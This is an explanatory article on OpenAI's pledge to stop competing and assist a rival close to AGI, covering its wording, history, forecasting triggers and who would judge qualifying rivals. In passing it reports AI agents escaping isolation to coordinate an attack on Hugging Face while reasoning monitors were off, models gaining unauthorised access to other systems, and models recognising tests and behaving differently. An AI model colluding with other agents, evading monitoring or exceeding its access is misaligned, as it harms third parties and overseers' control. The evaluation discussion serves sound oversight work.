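# Promises by AI Labs to Stop Competing and Assist a Rival Close to AGI

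## What the promise says and who has made it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In April 2018 it published a short statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter promises that if another project that has the right values and takes safety seriously gets close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI has never acted on this promise, which is usually called the stop-and-assist clause, the assist clause or the merge-and-assist clause.

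### The parts of the clause

OpenAI's clause is a few lines long and appears under the heading "Long-term safety". Where a rival project is both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and nears AGI ahead of OpenAI, the company writes, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but says a typical trigger "might" be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

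Those lines hold seven separate parts, and they differ a good deal in how much they pin down.

| Part | Charter's words | What is firm | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualifying project | "value-aligned, safety-conscious" | The project must fit both descriptions | Whose values count, and what proves caution |
| Closeness to AGI | "comes close" | The duty starts before anyone has built AGI | How close, and by what measure |
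| Arriving first | "before we do" | The rival must be ahead of OpenAI | How far ahead, and what happens in a near tie |
| Stopping | "stop competing with" | OpenAI gives up competing with that project | Whether this covers research, products or both, and for how long |
| Assisting | "start assisting" | Standing aside is not enough | Whether the help is staff, computing power, money or something else |
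| Agreements | "case-by-case agreements" | OpenAI will settle terms for each case | Who signs, and what happens if talks fail |
| Example trigger | "might be" | Nothing | Whether this threshold or another one applies |

The pledge's firmest wording is "we commit", where OpenAI could have written that it intended or hoped to. OpenAI also made no exception for cases where keeping the promise would hurt it or conflict with its backers' interests. But the pledge is vague about nearly everything an outsider would need to tell whether it had taken effect. OpenAI named nobody to make that judgement and set no date by which talks must begin. AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, an entry in an independent catalogue of AI governance documents, summarises the pledge as applying "under specific conditions". This overstates its precision, because the only specific condition in the text is an example.

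The line about agreements makes OpenAI's help depend on the rival's consent, so the rival could refuse it or hold out for better terms. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the Charter does not specify whether OpenAI must stop during negotiations, or stay stopped if they collapse.

### The reason OpenAI gives

OpenAI's stated worry is that "late-stage AGI development" could turn into a race that leaves labs too little time to take proper care over safety. The Charter does not explain the mechanism, but it is easy to reconstruct. If two labs are both close to AGI, each could lose first place by testing for a few extra months, so each has a reason to cut the testing short, even if both would prefer to be careful. If the lab in second place drops out, the leader has time for those extra months of testing, and if that lab also lends its researchers, the leader has more people to do the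 work.

The clause sets a condition on the rival's character because yielding to a reckless project would end the race without reducing the danger. The reasoning is weakest when a third lab is close behind. OpenAI's withdrawal would remove the pressure on the leader if there were only two front-runners, but its promise does not bind the third lab, so the leader would still have a competitor to stay ahead of.

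Near the top of the Charter, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but would also "consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helped somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI. A board that chose to help a rival could cite this sentence to argue that it was carrying out the mission rather than failing at it. The sentence does not require OpenAI to help a rival, so the duty to do so comes only from the clause promising to stop competing and assist.

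Under the next heading, "Technical leadership", the Charter says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough. This is in tension with the promise to stop competing. The two passages are consistent if OpenAI means to compete until AGI is near and only then stop, and the phrase "late-stage" supports that reading. A lab following this plan would spend years hiring staff, attracting investment and forming habits suited to competition before it had to stop competing.

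### How OpenAI wrote the Charter

The best primary evidence is correspondence that came out in the lawsuit between two co-founders of OpenAI, Elon Musk and its current chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those messages and others that OpenAI released itself. On 2 April 2018, Altman sent Musk the full text of the Charter, said OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for thoughts. Musk, who was then leaving the board, replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later.

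The clause in that draft matches the published one except for hyphens, punctuation and a numeral. But OpenAI also changed the definition of AGI, which affects when the promise applies because the clause depends on a rival being close to AGI. The draft defined AGI by performance at most economically valuable "creative" work, and the published Charter drops the word "creative".

It is uncertain who wrote the clause. OpenAI names no author for the Charter, which it describes as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The only account that connects a person to the idea is second-hand. Tech Brew, a trade newsletter, summarised a New Yorker investigation that drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former safety lead at OpenAI who is now chief executive of its competitor Anthropic. According to Tech Brew, the notes show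 that Amodei advocated for a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter. He may not have drafted it, though, and the notes are one participant's record.

The emails reveal more about the mood in which OpenAI made the promise. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, made a similar case the same day. He put the 2016 operating expenses of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at about $250 million, and warned that a lab which could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research might be helping Google "for free". Anyone who shared that view would have seen a promise to yield to a front-runner as giving up little, because they expected OpenAI to lose anyway.

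Greg Brockman, another co-founder, did not share it. Replying to Musk that evening, Brockman proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and argued that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. The same email comes closer than anything else in the correspondence to an early statement of the clause's rationale. Brockman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build AGI safely and would not risk ruin in a "down-to-the-wire race" to get there. The remark comes under the heading "Moral high ground", which Brockman called "our biggest tool". So from early on, the idea behind the clause was both a view about danger and part of how OpenAI hoped to win the trust of governments and researchers.

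OpenAI has since paraphrased the clause in ways that alter it. In March 2019, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced a new for-profit arm and described the Charter as making OpenAI "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors then received less or nothing (OpenAI, 2019). The Charter doesn't mention merging, which is a more definite act than assisting. "Willing" is weaker than the Charter's "commit", and the paraphrase drops the requirement that the rival be safety-conscious. The mention of investors is new because OpenAI had none in 2018.

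Four years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This seems to mean help with safety work, which is narrower than the Charter's open-ended "assisting". Neither paraphrase replaced the Charter, whose wording did not change. However, OpenAI's newer principles of April 2026 omit stepping aside for a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

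### Promises that resemble it

Several other commitments sound similar but would work quite differently. A stop-and-assist promise requires the lab that makes it both to stop competing with a rival and to help that rival.

A promise to stop competing and assist a rival is different from a promise to pause or to share safety research. A lab that pauses does so because its own model looks dangerous, and it can start again once it has fixed the problem, regardless of who else is competing. A lab that shares safety research can keep competing as hard as ever. OpenAI also promises this kind of sharing in its Charter, where it expects to publish less of its research over time but to put more weight on sharing work on safety, policy and standards.

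Promises to give away profits assume instead that the lab making them wins. OpenAI's 2019 structure, for example, capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit.

People most easily confuse the stop-and-assist clause with the "AGI clause" in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest outside investor. The software developer Simon Willison traced the AGI clause's history in a post of 27 April 2026, the day it appeared to end. By his account, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed (Willison, 2026). The AGI clause dealt with what a partner could use after OpenAI had succeeded, and did not require OpenAI to yield to a rival.

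OpenAI's clause is the best-documented promise of its kind. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of how experts regarded the idea. It reports a survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to take part between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The researchers chose these experts for their knowledge of the field rather than at random, and 51 responded. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could then suggest practices missing from the list.

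They suggested 50 more, but only two of those came from more than one person. Two people suggested an internal review board, and two suggested that AGI labs should have merge-and-assist clauses.

Two of the 51 experts thought the practice important enough to bring up unprompted. This does not mean that support was 4%, because nobody asked the other 49 whether they agreed. The two may not have reached the idea separately, since the researchers also held an online workshop for the same group of experts, and 21 of them attended. Schuett and colleagues compiled their original 50 statements partly from what individual labs were already doing or planning. They cite OpenAI's Charter for its definition of AGI, but did not include its best-known commitment in the list.

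Ratings of related statements suggest that the clause might have had a mixed reception. Pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.6, and 92% of respondents agreed with it. Practices that involve competitors had much less support. Letting researchers from other labs examine a powerful model before release scored 0.7, and notifying other labs before a release scored 0.4, the lowest of all 50 statements. Respondents did not have to explain their ratings, and some may have doubted that such cooperation was feasible without thinking it undesirable. Still, a stop-and-assist clause would require a lab to do far more than notify its competitors.

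The survey does not establish whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta has made a promise like OpenAI's. Amodei reportedly supported the clause while he was at OpenAI, but that does not commit Anthropic to it.

### OpenAI's present structure

When OpenAI published the clause, it was a nonprofit with donors and no shareholders. In 2019 it created a capped-profit company under its control, and in October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others affected. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. By 2026 the Foundation owned 22.5% of the PBC, Microsoft owned 23.3%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 54.2%. In April 2026 all but one of the Foundation's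 directors also sat on the PBC's board.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, subject to conditions in the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain, the campaign against OpenAI's original conversion plan, lists the stop-and-assist commitment in its *November update* as surviving along with the rest of the Charter. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, explains that the OpenAI Foundation's board has a four-person Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can block the release of a model.

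## When a rival counts as close to building AGI

OpenAI's only numerical guide to closeness is its example trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In forecasting terms, a project meets this condition if its median date for AGI, the date by which it is as likely as not to have succeeded, is less than two years away.

### What the example implies

A 50% chance of building AGI within two years implies a much lower chance over shorter periods. Suppose a project has the same chance, p, of building AGI each year until it succeeds. Its chance of failing two years running is (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.5 gives p = 1 − √0.5, or about 29% a year. The same calculation over 24 months gives about 2.8% a month. So a lab that followed the example would have to stop competing with a rival that would probably not build AGI in the coming year.

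The chance of success need not be the same each year, and it probably rises if AI speeds up AI research. A project with a 10% chance in the first year and, failing that, a 45% chance in the second would also just meet the trigger, because 1 − (0.90 × 0.55) is 50.5%. A board that acted on the trigger would be giving up the race even though the project had a 90% chance of not succeeding in the first year.

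Even if its probability estimates were accurate, then, a lab that stopped competing as soon as a rival met the trigger would often seem to have stopped too soon. About half of the rivals that only just met it would not have AGI two years later, and if the chance of success stayed constant, about a quarter would still not have it after four. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because OpenAI wanted to leave time for safety precautions, and a lab that waited until a rival was almost certain to succeed would leave very little.

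### When several labs are close

OpenAI's clause refers to a single project. Suppose three labs each have a 35% chance of building AGI within two years, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, yet no lab individually meets the trigger.

| Number of labs | Chance of at least one success if each lab has a 35% chance | Chance each lab needs for the joint chance to reach 50% |
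|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 73% | 21% |
| 5 | 88% | 13% |

If OpenAI is one of the three labs, it has two rivals, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 58%.

Treating the labs as independent overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. They buy similar chips, hire each other's staff and use many of the same methods, so an obstacle that stops one will probably slow the others. If all three succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is only 35%. A realistic figure would fall between 35% and 73%, and in much of that range AGI is likely even though every individual lab stays below the threshold.

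"Success" is also ambiguous. If it means building AGI at all, several labs can pass 50% at once, and the clause gives OpenAI no way to choose between them. If it means building AGI first, the labs' chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so three evenly matched labs would each have at most a one-in-three chance. None would meet the trigger, even if one of them was certain to succeed within two years. The example therefore works worst in a close race, the kind OpenAI said it was worried about.

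OpenAI could have tied its promise to the chance that anyone builds AGI within two years. That would identify a late-stage race more reliably, but OpenAI would need a separate rule for deciding whom to help.

### How the definition changes the answer

All of these probabilities depend on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so matching humans is not enough. OpenAI does not specify whether to measure that work by tasks, jobs or wages.

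Google's cloud division describes AGI differently, as able to "perform any intellectual task that a human can" (quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This definition is broader in that it covers "any" intellectual task rather than "most" work, but it leaves out physical work and only requires the system to perform a task rather than outperform people at it. A system that beat people at 60% of paid work but failed at some ordinary mental tasks would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Google's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives a looser version of OpenAI's definition, as systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work.

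Whether AGI must include physical work could alone determine whether a rival counts as close. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Altman called AGI "very close" but expected robots to have their equivalent of ChatGPT's popular breakthrough in two to three years, according to 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on a Chinese financial news site. If "most economically valuable work" includes a large share of manual jobs, a lab could be within months of automating office work and still fall outside the two-year window.

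### The evidence in late 2026

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the test closest to the Charter's wording. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored about 21%.

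By the Charter's standard, 41.3% is not AGI. It is less than half, and the index gives credit for matching a professional, while the Charter requires outperforming one. The index also covers only remote freelance projects, which are probably easier for software than nursing or construction. But the trigger requires only that a rival be close to AGI. The best score rose by almost 39 percentage points in 13 months, and at that pace it would pass 50% in about three more months. Progress may slow as the remaining projects get harder. Even so, someone who considered the index a fair sample of valuable work could easily defend a forecast that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of success.

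The other main evidence concerns how much AI speeds up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal benchmark results, computing use, staffing figures and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

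Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

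That range is wide enough that the choice of statistical method could determine whether OpenAI had to stop competing. If a forecaster thought Anthropic was four years from AGI at its old pace, doubling the pace would cut this to two years, exactly on the trigger's threshold. At 2.9 times the old pace it would be 1.4 years, and at 1.1 times, 3.6 years. The calculation also assumes that more progress of the same kind leads to AGI. This is doubtful because much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and a lot of paid work doesn't have clear answers.

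The two kinds of evidence conflict on whether anyone has AGI now. The index shows a large gap, while METR's findings concern how quickly a lab is progressing, not how far it has to go. They are easier to reconcile on whether a lab is close, because together they make a two-year forecast reasonable, though other forecasts are reasonable too.

### What lab leaders have said

OpenAI's leaders have described AGI as nearer than these results suggest. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring plan, quotes Altman's prediction that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, had told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the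 AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

Three days later, *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reported that OpenAI executives estimated the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected it to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. It is hard to see how both statements could be true under one definition of AGI.

Brockman's claim fits the Charter's definition poorly. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) objected in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not show superiority at most economically valuable work. Astra's later score of about 21% on the Remote Labor Index supports that objection. Brockman may have had a looser idea in mind. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual role, referring to the contract with Microsoft, and was now a "mission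 concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, reproduced in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). But OpenAI's promise to assist a rival still depends on the term, and Brockman's description does little to help decide when that promise takes effect.

These statements are also mostly about OpenAI's own progress, but the trigger requires a forecast of whether a rival, such as Anthropic or Google, will build AGI soon.

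### Knowing who is ahead

The clause applies only if a rival comes close "before we do". A rival can meet this condition without meeting the two-year forecast, and vice versa. Suppose a rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70% chance. The rival meets the example trigger, but if the two chances are independent and each accrues at a constant rate, OpenAI would build AGI first about 60% of the time.

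If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman claims, no rival can come close to building it first, and the promise can never apply. OpenAI has not formally declared that it has built AGI, so the clause presumably survives. Still, OpenAI could end its own obligation by making that declaration.

Anthropic led public rankings in November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. According to figures the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected that month, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Some people had already called publicly for OpenAI to yield to Anthropic.

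Rankings like these cover only the models that companies make available for testing, so they can underestimate a company that has a stronger unreleased model. According to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed on 8 September, five days after releasing Astra, that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

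The same goes for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump with no change in the underlying rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

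This secrecy probably biases a lab towards thinking that it leads. OpenAI's board can ask about OpenAI's unreleased models but normally sees only what rivals have released, so it compares OpenAI's latest work with a competitor's older work. Better information is hard to get. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI is one of those developers, and to apply its clause properly it would need the evidence that Anthropic has most reason to withhold from it.

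An evaluator with deep access to both labs could compare them and publish only which one is ahead. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, however, and judging one lab's pace does not show which of two labs is ahead.

### Forecasts, measurements and declarations

OpenAI chose a forecast as its example. A forecast can use every kind of evidence and come early enough to be useful, but informed people disagree. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while Anthropic's estimate six weeks before METR's report was at least 1.5.

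Even if a board combines several forecasts, people can still dispute how to combine them. If five advisers put a rival's chances at 20%, 30%, 45%, 70% and 90%, their average is 51% and their median is 45%. Under a better-than-even threshold, the duty to yield would depend on which of these the board had agreed to use. It would also be hard to prove a reluctant board wrong. If the board said 45% and the rival then succeeded, that would not refute the estimate, because events with a 45% chance happen often.

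Tying the promise to a measured capability avoids some of this. A lab could promise, for example, to yield when a rival's model passes 50% on the Remote Labor Index, and outsiders could check the result. But labs can game a test once something valuable depends on it. A rival could train its models for the test if it wanted OpenAI's staff or computing power, or withhold its best model from testers if it wanted to be left alone. OpenAI could also insist on a test that suited its own models.

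Small choices in how a test is set up can change the score even when nobody is cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up but 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Tests also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, yet the organisation behind the test would not call the model AGI, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?*. A clause that used this test in 2025 would have needed rewriting by now. METR's researchers have encountered the general problem that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

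The third option is to wait for a declared event, such as a lab's announcement that it has built AGI. The board would not have to forecast anything, but the declaration would come too late, because the race would already be over. Declarations can also be unreliable. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from enthusiasm about AI, announced twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI and Microsoft at one stage agreed to have an expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI, which would make the declaration more reliable but no earlier.

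An earlier event would be more useful. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Curi and colleagues. A similar announcement by a rival could require a board to commission a forecast, but not to yield straight away.

Anthropic's safety policy has something close to this mixture, with a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research that the company can meet through either observed or expected progress. Even with a written threshold, people disagreed about timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had also passed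 its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. A company can therefore apply a forward-looking trigger to itself. But Anthropic was judging its own models, with full access to them, and the judgement did not require it to stop competing. OpenAI would have to make a similar judgement about a competitor's models, with much less information and much more to lose.

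## Which rivals would qualify and who would decide

OpenAI's Charter requires it to help a rival close to AGI only if that rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and it defines neither term. A board that did not want to yield could therefore accept that a rival was two years from AGI and still refuse, saying it did not trust the rival's values or safety work.

### What the two conditions mean

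OpenAI seems to have used "value-aligned" to describe the people who would control AGI, since it applied the term to a "project" in the Charter and to an "organization" in its 2019 paraphrase. The term could also describe the rival's AI, because AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

It is less clear whose values those people must share, and humanity has no agreed list of values. If they must share the outlook of OpenAI's leaders, the main American rivals might well fail, since Amodei and Musk both left OpenAI after disagreements with its other leaders and went on to found Anthropic and xAI. The Charter's own principles are a better standard. OpenAI promises in the Charter to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. A rival could share those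 aims and still disagree with OpenAI about products, prices or how much research to publish.

A judge could look for evidence in a rival's stated aims, governance, safety practice or model behaviour. Stated aims are the weakest evidence because they are easy to declare and to change. OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during its restructuring, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company. Governance matters more because it determines who could later abandon those aims.

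The behaviour of a finished model is easier to test, but it can mislead. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. It also warns about evaluation awareness, where a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

OpenAI's worst known safety failure supports Apollo's argument. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company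 patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations. A judge who looked only at OpenAI's mission, nonprofit parent and released models would have missed these failures.

Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. None of the three companies would qualify as "safety-conscious" if the term required a clean record.

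The bar for "safety-conscious" should depend on how dangerous the race is, so a rival could meet it despite obvious faults, even if it were less careful than OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI's board put the risk of catastrophe at 8% if OpenAI built AGI without a race, 10% if the rival did, and 15% if they raced each other. OpenAI cannot choose the 8% because it cannot make the rival stop, but yielding would cut the risk from 15% to 10%. A requirement that the rival be at least as careful as OpenAI would rule this out. If the rival's figure were 20%, OpenAI should keep competing.

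### Safety frameworks and ratings

Most leading labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take. Having a framework is a sensible minimum requirement, but whoever judges a rival would also have to check that it follows its framework and decide which version counts. OpenAI has two frameworks, and one of them, the Preparedness Framework, commits it to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities in biological and chemical research, cybersecurity or AI research. Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment is missing from the other, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules.

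The weaker document may be better evidence of what OpenAI will do, because breaking it exposes the company to penalties under California's AI safety law. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the stronger document for 17 months, though it had announced in August that it would revise it. The stronger document also contained no specific safeguards for models with critical capabilities, even though OpenAI had already put its Astra model in that category for cybersecurity.

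Independent ratings make it easier to compare labs, but they can rely on what the labs report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asks them whether outside organisations tested a model before its release. OpenAI replied that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had helped test its models, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. A judge can learn from this reply who did the testing, but not whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the results had been bad.

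METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better model for judging a rival. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one. It assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A similar investigation could therefore help establish both how close a rival is to AGI and how careful it is. However, the participants decided which non-public information METR could disclose, so a rival could release only the flattering parts.

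### Assessors working inside OpenAI

Some labs have begun to let assessors work on their premises. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

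OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of their work at length, and Apollo and Transluce have also published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | How it will work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
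| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run; OpenAI also plans a second assessment, of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

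The assessors have much narrower access than an employee does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a "handful" of models, at least one for internal use only. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other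 staff.

Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or raise concerns with the SSC directly. OpenAI may ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the arrangement.

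Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the models that a decision on whether to yield would depend on. But the SSC will get the unredacted findings, so OpenAI has at least accepted that outsiders can pass secret evidence to a small group of directors.

But all of that evidence is about OpenAI. To judge a rival, the SSC would need the rival to admit assessors and let them share their findings. METR has already worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company would have to agree to a comparison that its competitor could use.

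### Three possible rivals

How hard the test is to apply depends heavily on who the rival is.

| Evidence | Anthropic | A Chinese lab that publishes its models | A government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Close to the Charter's | May be close, but the state could have different aims | Probably the national interest first |
| Governance | A PBC, as OpenAI now is | Hard to tell how far the state could overrule the company | No shareholders, but officials could turn AGI to military or political use |
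| Safety practice | METR has worked inside, mainly on the pace of research | Western assessors would have difficulty getting in | Secrecy laws could stop assessors from reporting |
| Model behaviour | Outsiders can test released models | Outsiders can download the models and study their internals | Possibly nothing available to test |

Anthropic is the easiest rival to judge and the most likely to qualify. Its record includes at least one kind of incident that should worry anyone judging it, but after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly call Anthropic careless on that basis. OpenAI's board could more easily argue that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI, or not ahead, than that its character disqualified it.

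A Chinese lab could do well on the model test and badly on the others. When a lab publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), researchers can examine the model without the lab's permission, but they would learn little about the lab's unreleased models or who would control its AGI. Nothing in the Charter excludes a foreign rival, and anyone deciding who qualifies who refused to consider one would be interpreting "all of humanity" to mean only part of it. But the promise to avoid concentrating power would justify rejecting a lab if its government could seize the technology. The same objection applies to an American government project.

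The word "project" in OpenAI's Charter is broad enough to include government projects. A government project might be safer in one respect, since it would have no investors pressing for a release. But OpenAI would have to take the project's values largely on trust, and an election or a war could change them. An international project with several governments on its board would fit the Charter better because no single country could direct it, though those governments might be slow to agree.

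### OpenAI's management and the PBC's board

If nobody assigns the decision, OpenAI's management will make it by default. Managers know the most about OpenAI's own models, choose what to put before the board and would conduct any talks with the rival. They would also lose the most. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would need fewer chips and less electricity, so a manager with shares in its suppliers could lose money even without owning any OpenAI shares.

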